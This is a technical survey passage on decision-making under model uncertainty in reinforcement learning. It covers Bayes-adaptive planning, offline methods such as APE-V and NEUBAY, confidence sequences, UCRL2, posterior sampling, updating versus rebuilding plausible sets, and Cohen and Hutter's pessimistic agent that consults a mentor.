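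Entropic risk can also be read as a softened worst case, in which an opponent may shift probability towards bad environments but incurs a penalty of 1/β for each unit of KL divergence from the posterior. The opponent's best choice gives the policy exactly its entropic score. Ni, Derman and colleagues apply the same identity to next states to explain the uncertainty penalties in algorithms such as MOPO. When β is small, the entropic score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so subtracting a penalty for uncertainty amounts to mild worst-case planning. The approximation gets worse as β grows. For the adaptive policy, it gives 9.31 at β = 0.1, compared with an exact score of 9.29, but 8.09 at β = 1, compared with an exact score of 6.77. Some papers call this approach "soft-robust", while others use that term for averaging over the posterior.

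### Policies that learn as they act

A policy, as defined so far, picks an action from the current state alone. The adaptive policy in the example doesn't fit this definition, because there is only one state and the later actions depend on the reward from the first action. Such memory is useless in a known environment, where the current state already contains everything relevant to the future, but in an unknown environment the history is evidence about which environment the learner is in. A batch learner can use this evidence too. Although it plans from a fixed log, its plan can specify how to respond to the new transitions its policy will see once it starts acting.

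The Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff developed in a 2002 thesis, makes this precise by adding the posterior μ to the state:

v(s,μ) = max over a of Σ p̄(s′ | s,a,μ) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′,μ′) ]

Here p̄ is the average transition probability under μ, and μ′ is the posterior after the learner has also seen the transition to s′. In the example, trying the risky action gives an average reward of 0.9 at the first step. With probability 90%, the learner then knows the environment is good and earns 9 over the remaining steps. Otherwise, it knows the environment is bad and earns 4.5. The expected total is 0.9 + 8.1 + 0.45, or 9.45. The recursion already includes the benefit of knowing more later, so the learner doesn't need a separate bonus for exploring.

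That benefit grows with the number of steps left. With T steps, trying the risky action raises the average return whenever the probability of a good environment exceeds 1/(T + 1). This threshold falls from 50% for one step to about 9% for ten.

Exact solutions are rarely feasible. With a Dirichlet prior, μ is a table of counts, and ten transitions from one state-action pair with 20 possible next states can produce about 20 million different tables.

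Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, applied the idea to learning from a fixed log. In one example, an image indicates which of four doors is unlocked. A learner trained on a limited set of images will sometimes misread a new one. If its policy is deterministic and has no memory, it then tries the same locked door forever, while an adaptive policy moves on to another. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy can perform far worse than the best adaptive one.

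APE-V trains an ensemble of value functions, each representing one plausible environment. The members start with equal weights. As the policy acts, the algorithm lowers the weights of members whose predictions don't match what happens, and the policy chooses actions that score well under the weighted average. In the door task, APE-V often succeeded even when only one member's prediction from the image was correct.

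The gains were smaller on other tasks. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a cautious version. After training on 200, it solved 31%, compared with 23%. On D4RL, a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots, Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement "relatively minor". They suggest that these datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open. APE-V also used a pessimistic method to train its value functions on D4RL, so those results don't show how well pure averaging works.

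### Which criteria fit the ordinary recursion?

Robust MDPs are popular largely because the Bellman recursion solves them one state at a time. Benyamine and colleagues ask which other criteria can replace the minimum in that recursion and still give the correct score. They consider criteria that depend only on the distribution of returns and never fall when the return rises in every environment. They also assume that transition probabilities in different states are independent and that the set of plausible values has no gaps. Under these conditions, only the worst case, the best case and, in one version of the problem, the average give the correct score.

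The proof rules out the others in stages. The recursion multiplies later values by discount factors and probabilities, so halving a gamble must halve its score. Entropic risk fails this test. With β = 1, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.38, but an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 0.57 instead of the required 0.76. The recursion also adds the values of different next states, so the scores of independent gambles must add up. Percentiles and CVaR fail this second test because independent errors partly cancel, as in the earlier ten-state example.

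By a known theorem, every remaining criterion must be a weighted mixture of entropic risks with different values of β. The scaling requirement rules out every β except zero, plus infinity and minus infinity, which correspond to the average, the best case and the worst case. Mixtures of these three fail because the score of a product of independent non-negative quantities must also equal the product of their scores. For example, an equal mixture of the best and worst cases gives a score of 0.5 to a quantity that is uniform between 0 and 1. The product of two independent quantities of this kind should therefore score 0.25, but it also ranges from 0 to 1, so it scores 0.5.

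The average value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation for the average transition probabilities if those probabilities are redrawn at every step, but it may not if they are drawn once and then stay fixed. Benyamine and colleagues distinguish these cases with an example in which a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability X or else ends. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. If X is drawn once, the average value of the state is 1.386. Putting this value into the Bellman equation, with X at its average of 0.5, gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386, or 1.347, so the equation doesn't hold. The value that satisfies it is 1.333, which is correct if X is redrawn at every step.

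The two values differ because staying is evidence that X is high. The probability of staying twice is 1/3 if X is drawn once and 1/4 if it is redrawn. But the worst value is 1 and the best is 2 in both versions.

If the environment is redrawn at every step, averaging over environments is the same as planning with the posterior mean, because each step's probabilities average to that mean. This is easy to compute but doesn't suit a batch learner, whose environment is unknown but fixed. In the ten-step example, redrawing would make the trial uninformative, and the best policy on average would be to play risky every time. When the environment is drawn once, maximising the average is NP-hard even with two equally likely candidates. Benyamine and colleagues credit this result to a 2007 thesis by Yann Le Tallec, and they list the status of CVaR and entropic risk as unknown.

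They also prove that any criterion that fits the recursion has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With a rectangular worst case, learning during deployment therefore cannot improve the guarantee. Fitting the recursion makes robust MDPs easy to solve, but it also means that experimenting has no value in them.

These results don't rule out other methods. A planner can use a lower bound on the score (as the percentile update does), improve a policy directly by gradient steps, or enlarge the state (as the Bayes-adaptive MDP does).

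### Caution that changes with the evidence

It is possible to combine caution with learning. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, keep the posterior in the state but replace the average over environments with a risk criterion at each step:

v(s,μ) = max over a of ρ_μ( E_θ[ r + γ v(s′,μ′) ] )

The expectation E_θ averages over the randomness within the environment that θ describes, and ρ_μ applies a criterion such as CVaR across the possible values of θ. If ρ is the average, the equation describes the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Applying the criterion at every step makes the plan time-consistent, so the learner never has reason to abandon it after seeing new data. Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the equation has a unique solution over an infinite horizon.

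The drawback is that the score becomes harder to interpret. Caution accumulates from step to step, much as it does with a rectangular set, so averaging the worst 20% of outcomes at every step doesn't give the mean of the worst 20% of total returns. Lin and colleagues show that for CVaR the nested score is at least as pessimistic as applying CVaR once to the total return. In the ten-step example the two are equal because the first trial resolves all the uncertainty.

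They tested the method on a gambler who bets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake, and a loss costs the stake. The true winning probability is 0.45, so betting 5 every time earns 10.5 on average, but the gambler doesn't know this probability and has only a log of past rounds. The table gives the average gain over 100 logs of each size.

| Method | 5 records | 10 records | 100 records |
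|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over the worst 60% | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Nominal model | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Worst case, updated as data arrive | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Distributionally robust, not updated | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With ten records, the nominal gambler refused to bet in 40 of the 100 runs because the log made the odds look unfavourable. The CVaR gambler also refused at first in those runs, but began to bet after seeing more rounds. The gambler sees the result of every round even without betting, so it gives up nothing to learn, unlike the learner in the ten-step example. The binomial formula predicts only about 27 refusals by the nominal gambler, which would raise its average to around 7.7.

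The version that did best was only mildly cautious, since the worst 60% includes most of the posterior. On an inventory problem with ten records, its average cost was 81.6, compared with 84.4 for the nominal model and 99.8 for the distributionally robust one. Its results also varied much less from log to log than the nominal model's. But the exact method took 49 minutes to solve this small problem, while nominal planning took less than three seconds. In both tests, the learner knew the correct family of distributions, so only one number was uncertain.

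### Averaging at scale

The most direct large test of averaging is NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), an algorithm that Ni, Derman and colleagues published in December 2025. It uses an ensemble of networks as an approximate posterior and seeks the highest average return without penalizing uncertainty.

Ni, Derman and colleagues first compared the two approaches on the earlier two-armed slot machine. The arm in the log pays 1 half the time, and the policy gets 100 pulls. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the learner always plays the known arm. Without a penalty, it learns to try the unknown arm first and keep it only if it pays better. This loses a little reward when the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot when it is much better. If every payout probability for the unknown arm were equally likely, always playing the known arm would earn 50 on average, and a learner told in advance which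 arm was better would earn 62.5. An adaptive policy can gain part of that difference. They also prove that averaging wins by a definite margin on some problems of this kind.

For larger problems, NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks on the log to predict rewards and next states.
2. Start from a recorded history, pick one network at random and let the policy act in the environment it predicts.
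3. Continue with the same network until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log.
4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of these imagined episodes and the real data.

Using the same network for a whole episode amounts to sampling one environment and keeping it fixed. Many earlier methods pick a new network at each step, which amounts to resampling the environment each time and gives the policy nothing stable to learn about.

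The episodes also have to be long, because a short one relies heavily on an estimate of all later value, which tends to be too high for actions missing from the log. After H steps, that estimate has a weight of γᴴ, which for γ = 0.99 is 95% after five steps but 13% after 200. NEUBAY's longer episodes typically lasted between 64 and 512 steps, far more than is usual. When Ni, Derman and colleagues shortened the episodes by lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The cut-off relies on the ensemble's ranking of its errors, not on their estimated size. It is still a form of caution, though milder than a penalty, because it keeps the policy from training on the predictions on which the ensemble disagrees most.

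Ni, Derman and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. For the last two benchmarks, NEUBAY is compared with the best other method that learns a model of the environment.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
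| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (finding a goal) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average score was lower than the best cautious method's on all four benchmarks, but it set a new record on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This partly supports the lesson from the slot machine example, that averaging helps most when the log lacks good actions.

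Comparing different algorithms can't isolate the effect of caution, so Ni, Derman and colleagues also added uncertainty penalties to NEUBAY itself and, separately, removed its memory. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out tasks where the score was zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Small penalty (0.2) | Large penalty (5) | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
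| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Penalties didn't help on average, but they made a large difference on some datasets. The score rose from 54 to 106 on one medium-quality hopper dataset and from 25 to 48 on another hopper dataset generated by random behaviour. Each dataset needed a different penalty.

Removing the memory had little effect on locomotion scores and slightly improved results on NeoRL. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion that such datasets leave a learner little to learn during deployment. The locomotion scores are therefore better evidence that a learner can do without penalties than that it benefits from adapting.

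The scores are also averages, which favours a method that maximises the average. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, NEUBAY scored 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23 between training runs, while CBOP, a Bayesian method with an explicit penalty, scored 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who could train and deploy only one policy might reasonably choose CBOP. Ni, Derman and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by measuring performance in the true environment. This is common practice, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but a learner with only logged data can't do it.

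In a September 2026 position paper, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that the goal of offline learning should change when a policy will keep learning after deployment. If training gives an action almost no probability, the policy may never try it again, even if later experience would have shown that it was good. They propose training "adaptive policy priors", which retain a history of what has happened, keep uncertain actions available and correct their own mistakes. Similarly, they argue that supervised fine-tuning of language models may narrow the range of behaviour that later training can build on. They suggest testing adaptability by adding up returns over several episodes in a range of environments, including some where conditions have changed since the log was collected, which few existing benchmarks do.

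### When caution is worth its cost

Adapting helps only if the learner can use what it learns. A doctor choosing a single treatment, or a firm deciding where to build its only factory, may never get a second step. Trying the risky action then has no value as an experiment, so its threshold rises from 9% to 50%. The same is true if the evidence arrives too late, as when a side effect appears years after treatment.

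The trial must also leave the learner able to continue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the environment is bad, in which case the risky action loses 30 and ends the process. The risky action still has an average return of 6, compared with 5 for the safe action. Maximising the average takes the possible loss into account, but accepts a 10% chance of losing 30 for an average gain of 1. A decision-maker who couldn't survive that loss should use a different criterion.

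Irreversible harm also makes the decision much more sensitive to errors in the posterior. In the original example, trying once is better on average unless the probability of a bad environment exceeds 91%. When the trial can cause a loss of 30, that threshold falls to 12.5%. If the true probability is 15% instead of 10%, the average return from trying drops to 4 and the learner should have played safe. A log rarely contains enough data to distinguish 10% from 15%, especially if nobody has tried the action before. Planning for the worst case doesn't depend on these probabilities, but it guards against the dangerous environment only if the plausible set includes it.

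Those who argue for averaging accept part of this. Ni, Derman and colleagues recommend bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical, and Ni, Jain and colleagues write that adaptability "does not rule out moderate conservatism". A simple compromise is to choose the policy with the highest average return among those whose worst-case return stays above a set floor. In the original example, a floor of 4 lets the learner try the risky action, because its return can't fall below 4.5. When the penalty for a failed trial is 30, the same floor rules the action out, whether the posterior probability of a bad environment is 10% or 1%.

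## How should the plausible set change as data arrive?

A learner that keeps collecting data recomputes its plausible set many times, and the results so far influence what it samples next. An ordinary confidence region doesn't account for either, because its guarantee covers a single set computed from a sample whose size was fixed in advance.

### Looking more than once

A 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of datasets at any one sample size, but which datasets it misses changes as observations are added. The share of datasets in which it has missed at least once therefore keeps growing. The table shows this share for a learner that recomputes the interval after every observation, where observations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as for a fair coin.

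| Observations so far | Ordinary 95% interval | Has missed at least once | Interval valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.31 | 19% | ±0.60 |
| 100 | ±0.098 | 37% | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 | 53% | ±0.065 |

If the learner keeps collecting data forever, the ordinary interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point. Someone who stops only when the interval excludes 0.5 will therefore eventually stop, even if 0.5 is the true value.

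Letting results decide what to sample next can also bias the learner's estimates. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was 1. The learner's final average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The estimate is too low on average because a second try can correct a lucky first result, but the learner never tries again after an unlucky one.

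The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the truth together with the stated probability:

Ordinary intervals: for every t, Pr( θ is in C_t ) ≥ 1 − α

Confidence sequence: Pr( for every t, θ is in C_t ) ≥ 1 − α

Here θ is the unknown quantity and C_t the interval after t observations. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes, the key difference is that "for every t" has moved inside the probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to being valid at whatever moment the learner chooses to stop, by any rule. They give an explicit formula, which produced the last column of the table:

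sample mean ± 1.7σ √( ( log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α) ) / t )

where σ is 0.5 for outcomes between 0 and 1. The proof divides time into stretches, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, and gives every stretch a share of the error probability α. By time t there have been about log t stretches, so the current share is a power of 1/log t, and taking its logarithm gives the log log term. This term grows so slowly that the width still shrinks almost like 1/√t. The price of unlimited looking is therefore modest. A sharper bound that Howard and colleagues compute numerically stays within twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

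Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the learner can also intersect them without lowering the confidence level. Any environment it has excluded then stays excluded.

A posterior needs no such correction, since it depends on the data, not on why the learner collected them. If the prior is right, a 95% credible region contains the true environment with 95% probability at any stopping time. That probability is again an average over the prior. In a single fixed environment, a credible interval from a uniform prior is nearly the same as the ordinary interval, and it will also eventually exclude the true value.

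### Acting on the best plausible environment

The learner can use a set that stays valid to decide what to try next. A robust planner judges each action by the worst environment in the set, while an optimistic learner judges it by the best. In the earlier example with two actions, the robust planner took the familiar one. An optimistic learner takes the less tried one, because its best-case value is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the familiar action. The learner gains if the action is as good as hoped, and otherwise the new data shrink the radius and the learner stops overrating it.

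The best-known algorithm of this kind is UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It runs in episodes:

1. Compute the observed frequencies and average rewards for every state and action.
2. Build a plausible set from them. At time t, the L1 radius for transitions is √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / n(s,a) ), and a similar interval covers each reward.
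3. Find the policy and the environment in the set that together give the highest average reward. The Bellman recursion does this with a maximum where the robust planner has a minimum, by moving as much probability as the radius allows to the best next state.
4. Follow that policy until the count of some state-action pair has doubled, then return to step 1.

The log t in the radius keeps the set valid over time. The probability that the set excludes the true environment at time t is at most δ/(15t⁶), and these probabilities sum to less than δ however long the learner runs. The formula is far from tight. With 20 states, two actions and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.1 takes about 600,000 transitions per state-action pair, compared with 4,100 for the fixed-sample formula. Much of the increase comes from multiplying the number of states by log t, which is convenient but unnecessary, since a union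 bound over times only requires adding the two.

Theorists measure such algorithms by regret, the reward that the best policy would have collected over T steps minus what the learner did collect. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 D S √( A T log(T/δ) )

The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. While the set contains the true environment, the best reward achievable in the optimistic environment is at least as high as in the true one, so regret can't exceed the gap between the optimistic prediction and the reward the agent collects. That gap per step is at most of the order of D times the radius, which shrinks like √(S/n). Adding up 1/√n over all visits to the SA state-action pairs gives about √(SAT), and multiplying by D√S gives the bound, DS√(AT).

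Regret that grows like √T means the average loss per step goes to zero, but the constants in the bound are large. For 20 states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds T, the largest possible total loss, until the learner has taken about 2.3 billion steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below 0.015√(DSAT) in the hardest environments. That left a gap of √(DS) between their upper and lower bounds, which later work narrowed by using variances. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves an upper bound of √(DΓSAT) up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of next states any action can reach. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) gives a bound of √(DSAT) for its algorithm,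 UCRL-V, which would close the gap.

All of these bounds assume a finite diameter, which means the learner can always get back from a bad state. Jaksch and colleagues consider this assumption necessary for any interesting regret bound. Optimism becomes dangerous when it fails. In the earlier example where a failed trial loses 30 and ends the process, an optimist takes the risky action as long as one good environment remains in the set, however improbable.

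### Drawing one environment from the posterior

Posterior sampling explores without building a set at all. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. In the version that Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed, the environment restarts after every H steps:

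1. Start with a prior over environments.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the current posterior.
3. Compute the best policy for that environment and follow it for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the new transitions and return to step 2.

The learner follows each policy with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. As the posterior narrows, draws from it become more similar and exploration gradually stops.

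In the earlier ten-step example, the risky action has a 90% chance of being the better one. If each step counts as an episode, the sampler tries the risky action at once in 90% of cases and after a short delay in the rest, for an average return of 9.40. An optimist tries it immediately and gets 9.45, the best possible. Osband and colleagues point out that posterior sampling is neither Bayes-optimal nor an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. It is attractive computationally because each episode requires solving just one ordinary MDP.

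They prove that its expected regret is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for any prior. The proof uses the fact that, given the data, the drawn environment and the true one have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is the same in both on average. The learner's expected regret therefore equals the expected gap between what its policy would earn in the drawn environment and what it earns in the true one. That gap shrinks as data accumulate on the states and actions the policy visits. The proof uses confidence sets but the algorithm does not, so a loose set weakens the bound without affecting the learner's behaviour.

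This is why Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, expect posterior sampling to outperform optimism. Their example has one action, which leads with equal probability to any of 2N states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The action's value is 0.5, and averaging the rewards from n episodes would estimate it to within about 1/√n. With 100 next states and 1,000 episodes, even the fixed-sample L1 set, at 90% confidence, has a radius of 0.38, which puts the optimistic value at 0.69. The values in posterior draws mostly lie between 0.47 and 0.53.

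Better intervals for each state would not fix this. Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly but has to estimate the 100 rewards from ten noisy observations each, with a standard deviation of 1. Under a standard normal prior, its uncertainty about each reward is about 0.30. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the uncertainty about their average is only 0.03. If the learner is optimistic and adds one standard deviation in every state, it overrates the action by 0.30, ten times the uncertainty about the average. Rectangular sets therefore make optimistic planning too optimistic for the same reason that they make robust planning too cautious. In general, for S states, the corner of the rectangle overshoots by a factor of about √S. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) repeats this argument as its reason for preferring sampling.

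A posterior draw varies each state independently, so the errors cancel. Osband and Van Roy use this to improve the bound for posterior sampling to H√(SAT), provided that the prior is an independent Dirichlet for each state and action. They also tested how learning time grows with the length of a chain, using chains of up to 100 states where the only rewarding policy is to head right at every step. Under the bounds, doubling the chain's length should multiply UCRL2's learning time by 32. For posterior sampling the factor is 8, if their conjectured stronger bound of √(HSAT) is correct. The measured times closely matched both figures. The chains were nothing like typical draws from the uniform prior that the sampler used.

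| Algorithm | Regret bound, without constants and logarithms | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | Every environment |
| UCRL2 with Bernstein sets | √(DΓSAT) | Every environment |
| UCRL-V | √(DSAT) | Every environment |
| Posterior sampling, 2013 | HS√(AT) | On average over any prior |
| Posterior sampling, later proof | H√(SAT) | On average over a Dirichlet prior |

Osband and Van Roy went further and argued that an optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as sampling would probably be intractable, because optimising over a set of the right shape can be NP-hard. This hasn't held up well as a general prediction for small environments. In 2017, Mohammad Azar, Osband and Rémi Munos proved a regret bound with a leading term of √(HSAT) for a tractable optimistic algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated values without searching a set of environments. The looseness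 comes from rectangular sets, which optimistic algorithms don't have to use.

The last column of the table also matters because an average over the prior gives little information about an environment that the prior makes improbable. Suppose a known action succeeds half the time and an untried one succeeds 80% of the time, but the learner's prior for the untried action is equivalent to 50 imaginary trials with ten successes. A draw from this prior exceeds 0.5 about once in 216,000 episodes, so the sampler will almost certainly never discover the better action. A data-only optimist would try it immediately. Agrawal and Jia's incorrect lemma, described earlier, was part of an attempt to prove a worst-case bound for a variant of posterior sampling. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) later proved such a bound for episodic problems,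 using an algorithm that draws several samples and acts on the most favourable one.

### Updating the old set or building a new one

A cautious learner that holds a set of priors and judges each action by its value under the worst of them must decide how to update that set as data arrive. It can apply Bayes' rule to every prior and keep the resulting posteriors, or it can compute a new best estimate and draw a fresh set around it. Both methods seem reasonable, but they can lead to opposite decisions.

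Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, gives a minimal example. The environment is either H or L. The learner's nominal probability for H is 0.5, and it guards against every value from 0.3 to 0.7. A signal then arrives that has a probability of 0.8 in H and 0.2 in L. Bayes' rule raises the nominal probability to 0.8 and moves the ends of the interval to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

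A learner that rebuilds might instead use the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, which is centred on the new estimate and narrower than the original interval. The learner must now choose between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 in H and −1 in L. If H has probability p, the bet's expected payoff is 2p − 1.

| Set after the signal | Worst-case value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Updated, 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.26 | Safe payoff |
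| Rebuilt, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.40 | Bet |

If the learner planned ahead with the original set, it would decide to play safe after this signal. But when the signal arrives, the learner rebuilds the set and bets. Its probabilities are all correct, but it now judges the plan by a different standard. Yan calls the resulting loss, measured by the original set, the price of relearning. Here it is 0.30 − 0.26, or about 0.04.

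The signal multiplies the odds of H by four under every prior, so on a logarithmic scale the whole interval shifts without changing its width. That width stays at 1.69, while the rebuilt interval has a width of 1.35. Any rule that narrows the set on this scale gives a different result from updating the earlier set by Bayes' rule.

Yan turns this into an impossibility theorem. A set cannot contain more than one distribution, always agree with the Bayesian update of its earlier self, and shrink to a single point. The conditions are as follows:

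- There are finitely many candidate environments, and the rule builds each set continuously from the current nominal posterior.
- The evidence can be arbitrarily weak, and it can shift the odds between the candidates in every direction.
- The point to which the set shrinks still gives every candidate a positive probability.

These conditions limit the result considerably. The example doesn't satisfy them, because its signal always multiplies the odds by four or by a quarter, never by a factor close to one. The last condition also excludes the ordinary case in which the data eventually identify the true candidate. After five positive signals in a row, plain updating gives an interval from 0.998 to 0.9996, so it converges on the truth. The theorem rules out narrowing the set faster than plain updating does while the learner is still unsure which candidate is true.

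### What consistency requires

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows that, under its axioms, a worst-case decision-maker never reverses its own plans if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates the set by Bayes' rule, prior by prior. A rectangular set contains every combination of one prior's beliefs about the next observation with other priors' beliefs about what follows. The term means nearly the same thing for robust MDPs.

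Updating alone isn't enough, because it can make a cautious decision-maker reverse its preference in a predictable way. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" may win with probability as low as 1/3, since there may be no green balls. The cautious choice is therefore "blue or green". If the decision-maker then learns that the ball is not green and updates every prior, the lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so it would rather have chosen "red or green". The reversal was predictable because both bets would have won if the ball had been green.

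Making the set rectangular removes the reversal but can weaken guarantees. The decision-maker must now combine the worst belief about green with the worst belief about red given not green, even if no single urn fits both. The guarantee for "blue or green" falls from 2/3 to zero, although two thirds of the balls are known to be blue or green. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theory without it must also explain how a decision-maker's present and future selves settle their conflicts. A rectangular set also does not help a learner that rebuilds its set as data arrive. Yan shows that rectangularity makes plans consistent within one set, while the reversal comes from replacing that set with another.

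### The case for rebuilding

For most of the plausible sets in the earlier sections, rebuilding the set is the only way to learn, and every radius that shrinks like 1/√n comes from rebuilding. A set of environments amounts to a set of priors that are each certain of one environment. Bayes' rule cannot change a prior that is already certain, so updating would remove an environment only if the data made it strictly impossible. After a thousand transitions, the set would be almost as wide as at the start.

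Choi and Li rebuild the set of threat types in their surveillance planner for this reason. They prove that its plans come to match a nominal planner's once only the true types remain. A planner that kept the full list would stay equally cautious on every mission, however much data it had collected.

Even when updating shrinks a set, it may shrink it too much. Yan applies the theory to a shop that sets prices while learning how sensitive demand is to them, with a normal distribution for the unknown sensitivity. If updating starts from a set of prior means, the range of estimates shrinks in proportion to the posterior variance. A rebuilt set shrinks only in proportion to the posterior standard deviation, as the actual uncertainty does. In data on three brands of orange juice from 83 stores, the rebuilt set was 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as the updated one. If the rebuilt set held 95% of the posterior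 probability, the updated set would hold only 62% to 77%. The imprecise Dirichlet model's intervals became too narrow for the same reason.

In Yan's simulations, the wider set lowered revenue over 20 periods for all three brands. It made the shop charge lower prices to guard against more sensitive customers. Sales at low prices reveal less about sensitivity, so the uncertainty lasted longer. These results come from a fitted model, since the shops never used either method.

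Yan does not claim that the original set is better informed than the rebuilt one, and writes that concentration "is not undesirable". The price of relearning measures disagreement with an earlier standard, and a learner with much more data may have good reason to disagree. It matters most when someone approved a plan because of the original set's guarantee. It is zero when the best action under the original set leads every alternative by more than twice the largest change that rebuilding makes to any action's value, because the learner then chooses the same action with either set.

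## Can a posterior pick a short list of world models that bounds the risk of harm?

Most of the plausible sets described so far rely on counting transitions, which helps little when situations never recur or the rules change over time. A learner can instead use complete world models as its hypotheses. A world model is any rule, such as a computer program, that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. The learner starts with a prior over a finite or countable collection of models, updates it by Bayes' rule, and guards against the models with the most posterior weight. Since each model is complete, the worst case is a single coherent world, whereas a rectangular set lets an opponent combine the worst parts of several.

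### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent of this kind. At each step, the agent lists models in decreasing order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β. If four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a β of 0.9 gives a list of three. The agent then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over the list.

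Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from their posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. The agent asks the mentor to act when this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when that worst-case value is zero.

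Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c depends on a second model, a pessimistic twin of the true environment. The twin matches it exactly until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models give every observation the same probability, so the data can't change the ratio of their weights, and c is that ratio. While the twin is on the list, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to specify E in advance, or even think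 of it.

The guarantee can require an extremely long list. If w is 0.001 and the twin is 1% as probable as the truth, 95% safety requires a list that holds 99.99995% of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the truth gains weight before the agent takes over. This raises w but leaves c unchanged.

The theorems assume that the true environment is in the collection with positive prior weight, that the mentor's policy is in a separate countable collection, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The collection must also contain the twin, which requires that some program can recognise E within the computing limits that define the collection. The performance results hold only in the limit and give no convergence rates. The safety theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes.

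The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

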